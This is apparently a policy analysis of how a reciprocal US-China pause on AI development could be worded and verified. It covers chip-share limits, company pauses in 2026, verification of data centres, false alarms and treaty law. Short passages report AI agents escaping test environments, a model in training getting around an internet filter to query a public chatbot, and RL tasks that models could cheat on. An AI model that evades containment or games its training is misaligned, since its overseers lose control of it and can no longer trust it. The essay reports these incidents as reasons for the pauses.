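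A limit on the share of chips used for AI development lets developers keep doing every kind of work and changes only the amount. But it allows more development as a company grows. Under a 20% limit, a developer with 100,000 chips that uses 60% of them for development would have to cut that from 60,000 chips to 20,000. If it then doubled its chips every year, it could use 60,000 for development again in about nineteen months. The limit also favors large companies. A cloud provider with a million chips could use 200,000 for AI development, ten times as many as a start-up that has 100,000 chips and uses them only for AI. The parties would have to decide whether the provider may count chips it rents to other firms toward its total.

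### How companies wrote their own pauses in 2026

AI companies adopted the only pauses that have taken effect, after agents broke out of test environments in the summer. Each company chose the scope of its own pause.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July and August | RL on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned frontier RL run, for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, work on products | The large run restarted on 28 August, while OpenAI still held back some smaller experiments |
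| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | RL and internal inference resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks; outside cyber evaluations of those models | Other RL, released models | Most RL had resumed by 31 August; some environments were waiting for review or better monitoring |
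| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, until at least January | Smaller-scale internal research | Anthropic will extend the delay if security is not good enough |

**OpenAI in August.** None of these pauses has a limit in FLOP. OpenAI came closest in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which distinguished the largest run from smaller-scale work. But size was a poor guide to what the company did. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and moved safety work to more secure systems first. By 1 September the largest run had resumed and some small ones had not, because OpenAI had approved each job according to how well it could contain the model.

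OpenAI's pause also had broad exemptions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued, which allowed for most gray-zone activity.

**OpenAI in September.** The next pause was wider, but its scope is ambiguous. On 20 September a model in a training run got around a filter and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, decided not to resume training that model, and paused the rest of its "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" on its most capable models (quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, 2026). If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, the company stopped all training of its best models, including pretraining. If it applies to all three activities, pretraining could continue, since it doesn't involve tools.

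The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) described OpenAI's pause as a halt to the training of its latest models. When the pause ended after 11 days, OpenAI announced that it had resumed RL training and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't mention pretraining, which fits the narrower reading but doesn't prove it. The announcement also suggests that the ban on tool use covered OpenAI's own work, not its customers'.

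The September pause needed an exception from the start, because OpenAI made further security testing a condition for ending it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company ran teams of AI agents that tried to break out of its research environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws. Agents that can do this are using tools, so if they ran on OpenAI's most capable models, the company was doing one of the things it had paused. This was sensible, because testing containment requires something that tries to escape, but a rival watching from outside might have called it a violation.

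Anthropic's August pause used a different unit, the RL environment, which is a practice task together with its tools and scoring program. The company stopped the environments it judged riskier and built a classifier, a program that detects attempts to escape, before restarting them. In April it had tried a narrower measure, freezing changes to its RL environments for about a month, mainly because it was producing them faster than it could check them. More than 10% had problems, including tasks that a model could cheat on, and Anthropic put them back only after fixing them. A freeze on changes blocks new training material without forbidding training, an option that none of the four sample clauses includes.

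These cases suggest that activity definitions are the easiest to write quickly and adjust as the facts change. They worked because the company that wrote words such as "most capable", "higher-risk" and "pre-release" also decided what they meant. OpenAI and Anthropic could each settle an unclear case in an afternoon, but two governments could not, and each would suspect the other of choosing the convenient meaning. Anthropic distinguishes one company's decisions from pacing across a whole field, which it says should be "legible and verifiable". *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the August pauses, adds that neither company came near what campaigners mean by a pause, since each stopped only the parts of its work that it couldn't trust.

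### Ten acts under the sample clauses

The table applies the sample clauses to ten things a developer might do during a pause, each considered separately. The last column assumes that the developer has already used up its 20% for the quarter, since otherwise that column's clause would permit nearly everything.

| Act | Size, each run | Size, cumulative | Activity | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
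| RL run of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the developer's best model | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Five such runs in a row on the same model | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Small model distilled from the developer's own frozen model | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| New harness that adds ten points to the best model's score | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
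| Ten times more reasoning for each customer's answer | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Test of a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts weights) on a tiny language model | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Fine-tuning to repair a safety fault | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Agents running experiments on training methods | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Unclear |
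| Protein model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| New language model pretrained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and better methods | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |

The clauses agree only in permitting longer reasoning, even though by Ord's estimate it is one of the fastest ways to get more out of an existing model. The result clause permits it because its testers could already spend up to $300 on a task. If the developer spent $3,000 on a task, the system might pass the ceiling without the test detecting it.

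Only the result clause forbids the new harness, which changes no weights and needs no large computation. A new harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. If the aim is to limit what AI can do, the result clause is right. But an outside programmer can write a harness for a model that is on the market, and the clause would make the government responsible for that person's software.

The protein model exceeds the size limit, though it can't write code, plan an attack or do AI research. The activity clause covers only general-purpose models, so it exempts the protein model. The result clause also exempts it, because it would score close to zero on general tests. A size clause needs an exception for such models, like the one the MIRI draft has for medical technology.

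The clauses treat the RL run in three different ways. Under the result clause, whether the run is allowed depends partly on who does it. A developer far behind the frontier could do it with little risk of passing the ceiling, while the leading developer would find out only afterwards whether it had passed. The size clauses permit the run, but the cumulative version then leaves the model only 10²² FLOP for everything else, so a repair the size of R1's safety training, around 10²² FLOP, might no longer fit. Under the share clause, a developer that has used up its quarterly allowance also could not fix a dangerous fault until the next quarter. Both the cumulative size clause and the share clause need a separate allowance for repairs.

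The activity clause's wording causes all three of its unclear answers. A language model with 100 million weights can respond to any question, usually badly, so it is hard to say whether it is "general-purpose". A safety repair is legal only if people wrote the examples and the developer did not use RL. Running agents is legal, but training small models with them may not be. Under the share clause, agents working for the company count as development, but agents that an outside researcher rents could count as service to a customer.

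A combination of clauses would work better than any single one. A cumulative size limit lets developers know in advance whether a training run is allowed, and a short list of forbidden activities would cover the RL run, the distilled model and the new pretraining run that the size limit permits. The two together would still permit the harness and the longer reasoning. A ceiling on results would cover the harness, but would lead to disputes about tests. The parties would probably have to accept that one clause will forbid some acts that another permits, and specify which clause takes precedence.

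### What each side would want from the wording

The United States has far more chips than China, and its models are only somewhat better. Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers put about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. The dataset was incomplete and is now more than a year old. It also counts machines by location, while Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. The estimates of the gap between models are newer:

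| Source | American lead |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | About six months if the United States paused alone |
| Industry estimate that IFP cites, 2026 | About eight months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Amodei's figure comes from a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). All three estimates are American, and Anthropic and its peers have reasons both to boast about the US lead and to warn that it is shrinking. President Trump told reporters in September that the country was leading "by a lot" and was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times. Still, a gap of months alongside a fivefold difference in chips suggests that Chinese developers get more out of each chip, through their own methods or distillation. A pause affects the two sides differently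 depending on which strength it leaves unrestricted, the American advantage in chips or the Chinese ability to get more out of each one.

**Inference.** If a pause leaves inference unrestricted, the advantage to the side with more chips depends on the task. Suppose the United States and China have the same frozen model, which solves a certain problem with checkable answers once in a hundred tries. If China has enough chips for 100 tries, its chance of success is 63%. The United States, with five times as many chips, gets 500 tries and a chance of over 99%. The advantage shrinks on easier problems. If the model succeeds once in ten tries, 20 tries give an 88% chance and 100 tries give nearly 100%. Because the United States has more chips, an American negotiator would want inference left out of the pause, and a Chinese negotiator would want it limited.

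**Distillation.** The two governments' preferences reverse on distillation because it mainly helps the country that is behind. The sample activity clause forbids training on another model's output, which is roughly what Washington wants. Beijing defends distillation as normal practice and would probably list only pretraining and large RL runs as paused activities.

**Efficiency research.** Better methods only partly favor the side that is behind. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result is worth as much to a country with many chips as to one with few, and published methods reach both. The side with fewer chips still gains relative to its rival because many experiments are small and need only a few chips, so a fivefold advantage in chips matters less in research than in inference. It would lose that benefit if AI agents did the research, because agents run on inference.

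**The ceiling.** The result clause forbids systems better than the best that "either party" had, and the two sides could argue over that phrase for weeks. It would let China use RL, distillation and new pretraining runs to close the whole gap while American developers waited, so the United States would give up its lead and get nothing in return. If the clause read "its own best system" instead, each country would freeze where it stood, and China would have to agree to stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. Scher and colleagues accept that their own treaty would cede the American lead, and they think the danger of racing to superintelligence justifies it.

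**Share of chips.** If each side could use 20% of its chips for development, a side with five times as many chips would keep its five-to-one advantage. Limiting both sides to the same number of chips would remove it. Naval powers faced the same choice in 1922, and the Washington Naval Treaty set a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan came to see the ratio as an insult, demanded equal limits, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

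IFP's proposals show how an American plan can unintentionally favour the United States. IFP asks that policies avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, and it recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI. In the same report, IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and more action against distillation. Under those controls, a pause that moved chips from research to inference would leave the United States with most of the world's AI work and China with less of what has kept it close to the United States.

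Chinese views on the wording are much harder to find, and no known Chinese government statement sets out what a training pause should cover. An institute at Fudan University has published an account of a laboratory's report on pausing, which concluded that one laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without making AI much safer. The report called for laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, under the same conditions and with effective verification. The institute was summarizing someone else's argument, so its account is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. Applying the same conditions would also be the difficult part, since an identical rule affects the two countries differently.

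The easiest compromise would exempt the activities each side is good at. The United States would get unrestricted inference, and China would get unrestricted distillation and efficiency research. Both governments could sign such a text quickly because it would restrict little beyond the largest training runs, but AI would continue to improve on both sides through the exempted activities.

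## What a rival can observe

Before signing any of these clauses, a government would want to know whether it could detect violations by the other side. For gray-zone activities, it would need to find a visible difference from the permitted work going on beside them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches: a state can check unilaterally, with satellite images and intelligence, or the other state can cooperate and prove what it is doing. Unilateral checks reveal the broad outline of a rival's effort, such as its spending on chips and power stations, but little about what the chips compute.

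According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't check what chips are doing until they know where the chips are. Article V of the MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in facilities that inspectors can visit. The owners keep their chips. The country submits a register of each cluster's location and hardware, updates it at least every 90 days, and gives two weeks' notice before anyone moves chips.

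Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because of how long that many chips would take to reach the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for pretraining a new model.

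Enforcing a lower limit would be even harder. Scher and colleagues expect governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite hard to find. A much higher limit would give little protection, since 1,000 H100s at the same rate would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

The two-year figure is less reassuring for gray-zone work, because the draft's post-training limit is ten times lower and most fine-tuning and distillation falls far below that limit. A search for chips could therefore uncover a secret pretraining project or a large RL project, but not small-scale work.

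### Checking what the chips do

Article VII would place continuous checks on the declared clusters. In the most informative check, the operator declares the code, model and inputs for every job. Inspectors then re-run a random sample of jobs on equipment they trust and compare the results. If 1% of the declared jobs were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The re-running is essential because self-reporting does not replace external oversight, as the UN's Scientific Advisory Board warns in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

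The records contain customers' data and the company's methods, which no company wants a rival government to read. Harack and colleagues propose using programs to check the records without exposing them, in a data centre that both countries have verified. According to Lawfare, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code ran on the right data but sees only the result. Some recent chips, including the H100, can already do this on a limited scale for work that isn't very sensitive.

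The tools for re-running jobs are still at the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing other checks on H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks them and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in making these tools look feasible, but even Amodo describes nothing near the size of a frontier data centre.

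Inspectors will probably be able to check inference before they can check training. *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute*, a 2026 working draft on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking inference first, and auditing finished models until the training checks are ready. To re-run an answer, inspectors need only the question, the settings and the finished weights. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so re-running a step from the middle of a run requires a copy of the model saved just before it.

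A simpler approach is to limit how fast machines can exchange data. Machines training one model together must repeatedly combine their adjustments to its weights. R1's 671 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 1.3 terabytes. Sending them all takes about seven minutes at 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster, and a training run needs thousands of such exchanges. Sending the text of an ordinary answer takes about a millionth of a second. Machines with slow links could therefore serve customers but could not train a large model together in a reasonable time.

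*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this approach promising because it could probably use existing technology and would be harder to fool than other simple measurements, but says it has many drawbacks. One is probably that the largest models need fast links between machines just to run. The check also depends on current training methods, which is one reason Article VIII restricts research on training across separate sites.

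The instruments would depend on inspectors on site to compare the chips with the register, make sure that nobody has altered the cables or measuring equipment, and confirm that idle chips are really off. The draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use the available methods can't verify. Permanent inspection has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras around the world. Those inspectors look for physical material, while inspectors of AI chips would mostly guard instruments that measure something the inspectors can't see. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks. Scher and colleagues accept that such differences might make the treaty look unfair.

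### How soon the checks could work

Harack and colleagues compared what states could verify in 2025 with what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
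| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A training pause is mostly a rule on computations in data centres, so on this estimate two rivals could not have verified one in 2025 but could do so by about 2030 if they had started work on it that year. The authors assumed that developers could train large models across many sites almost as efficiently as at one, that methods might improve quickly, and that military and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work which a treaty might have to cover. These assumptions make verification harder, so the authors' optimism about data centres is more convincing. But the estimate is about checking whether a computation follows a stated rule, and a ban on research would also need a rule defining which computations count as research.

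The serious effort has hardly started. IFP's optimistic count of about 50 people working on these tools is far too small for it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress a year later. (Scher also contributed to the Oxford review, so the two assessments are not fully independent.)

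The newest assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, gives no date. Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They also want the two countries to develop tools that both can trust and to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Many phrases in the sample clauses, such as "general-purpose" and "development", are not yet concrete enough to check.

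### Why RL is harder to recognise than pretraining

In pretraining, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle in step for weeks or months. RL alternates between different kinds of work. DeepSeek updated R1-Zero's weights once every 69 seconds on average, and the model spent much of the time between updates generating attempts at problems. The table shows what a monitor might measure in a data centre doing only one kind of work.

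| Measurement | Pretraining | RL | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and steady | Heavy at times | Usually lighter |
| How the chips spend most of their time | Updating weights | Often writing text | Writing text |
| The model's weights | Change constantly | Change at intervals | Stay the same |
| Requests from outside | None | None | Many |

Every part of RL also resembles something a pause might allow. A company generates many answers to a question to give a customer a better one, runs tests on code when it develops software, and updates weights when it fixes a model. These steps amount to RL only when the test scores are used to update the weights. To check for this, inspectors need the code, or at least the weights from before and after the update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that several of its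 checks, including chips built only for inference, are highly specific to the pretraining of today's language models.

The most useful difference between RL and serving customers is therefore whether the weights change. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and later confirm the company is still serving the same model. One of Amodo's sample claims is of this kind. Two governments would probably find it easier to check that companies serve only registered models than to measure how much RL each company does. They would still need other checks to find out whether a company had trained a model it wasn't serving.

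### The activities in order

Gray-zone activities are easier to observe if they need many chips in one place, change a model's weights, or leave evidence with someone else. The table lists them from most to least observable.

| Activity | Visible from outside | What monitoring in data centres could add | Permitted work it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying answers from a rival's closed model | Requests in the rival's own records | Training on the copied text | Heavy use by a customer |
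| Large RL run | Little beyond power use | Changed weights, code, heavy traffic | Serving customers |
| Fine-tuning or distilling the developer's own model | New version, if released | Changed weights, if done there | Repairs |
| More inference on each task | Better or longer answers, if the service is public | Total amount of inference | Ordinary inference |
| Small experiments on training methods | Published papers, hiring | Little | University research |
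| Research by AI agents | Almost nothing | Content of the agents' work | Ordinary programming |

Copying from a rival's closed model is the easiest activity for the rival to observe, because the rival runs the service and can see every request. Anthropic accused Chinese developers of such copying without any inspections. However, a company's records show who collected answers, but not how they used them. The company also has to persuade its own government and other governments, and it cannot publish its customers' data to do so.

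A large RL run ranks second only if inspectors can enter the data centre. Without inspectors, it would rank near the bottom, because the building looks the same in satellite images whether its chips are running RL or serving customers.

Fine-tuning and ordinary distillation also change the weights, but they need so little computation that they may never run on a monitored cluster. A rival might see the result when the developer releases a new version. More inference doesn't change the weights. A rival can buy access to a public model and measure the quality of its answers, so it would probably notice a better harness in a commercial product. But it would not see a government using the same model privately on a few hard problems.

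Small experiments are even harder to observe, since many can run on unmonitored chips and a company doesn't have to release anything. Research by AI agents is the hardest to observe because it looks like ordinary programming to anyone who can't read its content. Agents may also reduce the number of people involved, and people are the best remaining source of evidence about small-scale research.

### Checking research through people

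*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some around them and some based on people. Article IX of the MIRI draft relies on people because banned research may use hardly any chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work on related ones. An official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent misconduct. The American and Chinese officials would also track where these researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

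Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. The pool of people who could contribute is larger, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. Employment records can reveal a lot about a group of a few hundred. If thirty leading specialists in reinforcement learning all left for an institute that publishes nothing, inspectors would have a reason to ask what it does. The draft also suggests providing money and jobs for researchers whom a ban puts out of work. Its precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work.

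An embedded auditor would learn much more than an interviewer, but companies and governments would be less willing to accept one. Anthropic let METR's staff in, but that doesn't show that a company would admit a rival government's auditor. Even a domestic embedded auditor would be new in China. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (2026), Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

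Article X would protect whistleblowers by voiding any confidentiality agreement that stops them from reporting a violation, treating retaliation as a breach of the treaty, and having member states offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues think this could help expose large secret projects, which need many people, but admit that an effort by a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect. The protection would probably also work better in the United States than in China. Employees of American companies already criticise their employers in public, while a Chinese researcher who contacted American officials might be prosecuted as a spy despite the treaty.

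If these sources turned up credible evidence, either country could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But the draft requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. At first the council consists of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Refusing would look suspicious but would not prove a violation.

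None of this would exist in an informal pause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026). Preparing verification measures wouldn't require a treaty, and IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to do so. Until such measures are in place, each side would mostly have to rely on its intelligence services, its companies' records and whatever the other side's employees chose to say.

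### Why most alarms could be false

A test can be right most of the time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10% of rivals cheat, and a test flags 80% of the cheats and 20% of the innocent. Of 1,000 rivals, 100 cheat and 900 comply. The test flags 80 cheats and 180 innocent rivals, so 180 of its 260 alarms, or about 69%, are false. In general, if c is the share who cheat, d the share of cheats the test flags, and f the share of the innocent it flags, then

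share of alarms that are false = (1 − c) × f / [(1 − c) × f + c × d]

A real pause has one rival rather than a thousand, so c is a government's estimate of the probability of cheating before it knows whether there will be an alarm. In the example, an alarm should raise that estimate from 10% to about 31%, and no alarm should lower it to about 3%.

| Chance of cheating before the test | Cheats flagged | Innocent flagged | False alarms |
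|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 99% | 20% | 65% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 90% |

Catching nearly every cheat makes an alarm only slightly stronger evidence of cheating if the test still flags a fifth of the innocent, but cutting that share to 2% makes it much stronger. In the last case, the test flags cheats and the innocent equally often, so an alarm leaves the chance of cheating unchanged at 10%.

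Repeating a poor test is also likely to flag honest rivals. If each side ran the first test monthly and the errors were independent, a rival that never cheated would have a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year (1 − 0.8¹²). The LessWrong draft warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the parties treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It recommends that they measure the typical false alarms before the system is used, and agree on steps for further disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice.

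This matters most for clauses on small experiments and agents, where the available tests are closest to useless. If an alarm is more likely to be false than true, it can justify a question to the other side but not much more. A clause's wording can make the problem worse. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026), recalls the 2015 pledge in which the United States and China renounced the cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the pledge was unenforceable and short-lived. A clause that banned running agents "for AI research" would have the same weakness.

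The parties could instead base the rule on a later step that they can see. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods already works this way, because inspectors see the code of every declared run above 10²² FLOP even if they never find the experiment behind it. Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method in that code as evidence of banned research. This check would miss research that stayed on small clusters, and inspectors would have to be able to recognise a new method. But it would probably flag far fewer innocent researchers than a test based on who hires whom.

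## When gray-zone activity counts as defection

A government with good evidence of what the other government has been doing still has to decide whether that conduct is defection, which would justify treating the reciprocal pause as broken. People use "defection" for at least four kinds of conduct. The table gives an example of each, in an imaginary pause whose only rule is that neither country will allow a pretraining run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

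| Conduct | Example |
|---|---|
| Breaking the text | A developer pretrains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Defeating the purpose while keeping the text | A developer pretrains twenty models just under the limit and distils them into one, to match the forbidden model |
| Preparing to resume quickly | A developer builds a data centre, cleans data and tests methods, so that it can start a huge run on the day the pause ends |
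| Using a freedom both sides left open | A developer gives customers ten times more reasoning per answer |

A government can fairly complain if the other side breaks the text of the agreement, but not if it does something the agreement left open. Most disputes would be about how to classify a particular activity. For example, an RL run on an old model uses a freedom the agreement left open if both governments expected such runs to continue, but it defeats the agreement's purpose if they had agreed that neither side's best model would improve.

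### What treaty law can settle

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains most of international law's standards for deciding whether a party has violated a treaty's text or defeated its purpose. Article 26 requires parties to carry out a treaty in good faith, and Article 31 requires them to read its words in their ordinary meaning and in the light of its object and purpose. Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A material breach is either an unlawful repudiation or "the violation of a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose".

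Many violations fall short of a material breach. A country that reported a training run a week late would violate the MIRI draft, but its rival could hardly end the treaty over it. A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would clearly be a material breach.

The standard fits less well when a side complies with every provision but still defeats the treaty's purpose, because Article 60 requires the violation of a provision. The other side could argue that the text should be read in light of that purpose, so that twenty runs planned as one project count as one run. It could also claim a breach of good faith. The International Court of Justice accepted a similar claim in 1986, when it found that the United States had acted to deprive its friendship treaty with Nicaragua of its object and purpose by attacking the country and cutting off trade. Some judges disagreed, and the acts in that case were far more hostile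 than fine-tuning a model.

A 1997 ICJ judgment about dams on the Danube helps in judging whether preparing for a training run counts as defection. Czechoslovakia had built works for a diversion of the river that would breach its treaty with Hungary, and Hungary announced that it was ending the treaty while construction was still under way. The court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, so Hungary had acted too early. By that reasoning, a country that builds data centres and collects data for a future run has not defected until the run starts.

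These rules help less with an informal pledge. The Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states under international law, and a joint statement or a pair of announcements usually isn't one. Article 3 leaves such agreements with whatever legal force they otherwise have. In 1974, for example, the ICJ held that French leaders' public promises to stop atmospheric nuclear tests legally bound France. But a statement binds a state only if the state intended it to, and two governments that preferred a pledge to a treaty would probably word it to avoid being bound. The United States and China also don't accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so each would judge the other's conduct itself.

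The Convention's questions are still useful to a government judging a possible violation on its own. It can ask which part of the pledge the other side has violated, and whether the pledge's purpose depends on that part. If it can't name any part, its complaint is weak. Article 60 also lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, and an informal pledge could do the same.

### The argument from purpose

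Someone who finds the legal approach too narrow could argue as follows:

1. The pause exists to stop AI capability from growing.
2. Gray-zone work makes it grow.
3. The side that does the work knows this.
4. A side that knowingly defeats the purpose of a reciprocal pause has defected.

The conclusion that a side doing gray-zone work has defected, even if the agreement permits that work, rests on four premises that are all open to question. The argument is attractive because a partner who stops one kind of work and moves the freed resources into another doesn't seem to be pausing.

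Whether gray-zone activity counts as defection depends partly on whether the pause exists to stop growth, and people want pauses for different reasons. The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* did not call for a pause on AI development in general. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades, while keeping access to today's AI. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei delayed pretraining mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its next model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Small experiments don't defeat that purpose unless they use the people who should be working on security. In its October roadmap, Anthropic treats the pace of research and dangerous releases as separate policy questions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15,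 2027* (2026). Two governments might want only to preserve the balance between them, in which case gray-zone work would be harmless if both did it equally.

These purposes overlap, however. A pause meant to give safety researchers more time is less useful if the models keep changing, since researchers may have to repeat their work on each new version. Large gains would therefore defeat most of the purposes a pause could have, while small gains would defeat only the strictest.

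**Whether the work adds capability.** RL can add a great deal of capability to a model that has had little RL, but almost nothing to one that has already had a lot. Some post-training is done to repair safety faults. But these repairs can also raise capability, and small gains add up. Five independent 1.3x improvements multiply to 3.7x, although in practice gains overlap. The fair test is therefore how much a side has gained since the pause began, not how much any single run contributed.

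A second doubt is what the developer would have done without the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its compute for post-training as part of its normal cycle. If so, the post-training isn't a way around the delay, but the delay also sets the company back less than it appears to. A rival has stronger grounds for complaint when a developer moves chips from the forbidden run to RL and improves its old model faster than before.

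Whether gray-zone activity counts as defection depends partly on what the side knows. A company that scales up a familiar method can roughly predict the result, but a researcher trying a new idea can't, and a government may not even know what its companies' researchers are testing. Knowledge can also weaken an accusation of defection. If each side knew when it made the pledge that the other would continue its small experiments, both accepted a pause that allowed them.

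The strongest objection to treating an activity as defection only because it defeats the pause's purpose is that a side that could have asked for a ban and did not has weak grounds for complaint. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement that explicitly bans some research, so no negotiator could claim that nobody had thought of it. If the final text leaves research out, the natural inference is that at least one side wanted to keep doing it and the other gave way.

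There are three good replies to this. A government may have left an activity out because it couldn't check for it, without agreeing that its rival could do it at any scale. An informal pledge may involve no negotiation, for example if one side announces a pause and the other follows, so neither side gets to ask for limits. And nobody can ask for a ban on a method that hasn't been invented, so good faith matters most in that case. A government that foresaw an activity but couldn't check for it has a weaker excuse, since it could have stated its objection when it made the pledge.

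A charge of defection is most convincing when the parties have stated the purpose of the pause and the activity produces a large gain by a method the other side didn't expect. It is least convincing against familiar work that both sides were already doing when the pause began.

### What the nuclear test ban suggests

States have argued for decades about what a nuclear test ban still allows. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. It has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed but did not ratify it, so restraint has rested largely on each country's own moratorium. This arrangement is similar to a reciprocal pause.

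States that stopped testing nuclear weapons with explosions continued to study them. The United States simulates explosions on supercomputers and, since 1997, has run subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia has acknowledged similar experiments.

India refused to sign the treaty, partly because it thought a ban on explosions alone would let the nuclear powers go on improving their weapons in laboratories. It could point to the preamble, which includes the aim of constraining the improvement of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers replied that the negotiators had banned only explosions, and that they needed laboratory experiments to keep their existing weapons safe and reliable. When President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, his administration listed the activities it considered legal, including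 computer modelling and subcritical experiments. In the 25 years after 1996, no signatory resumed explosive testing because a rival was running such experiments.

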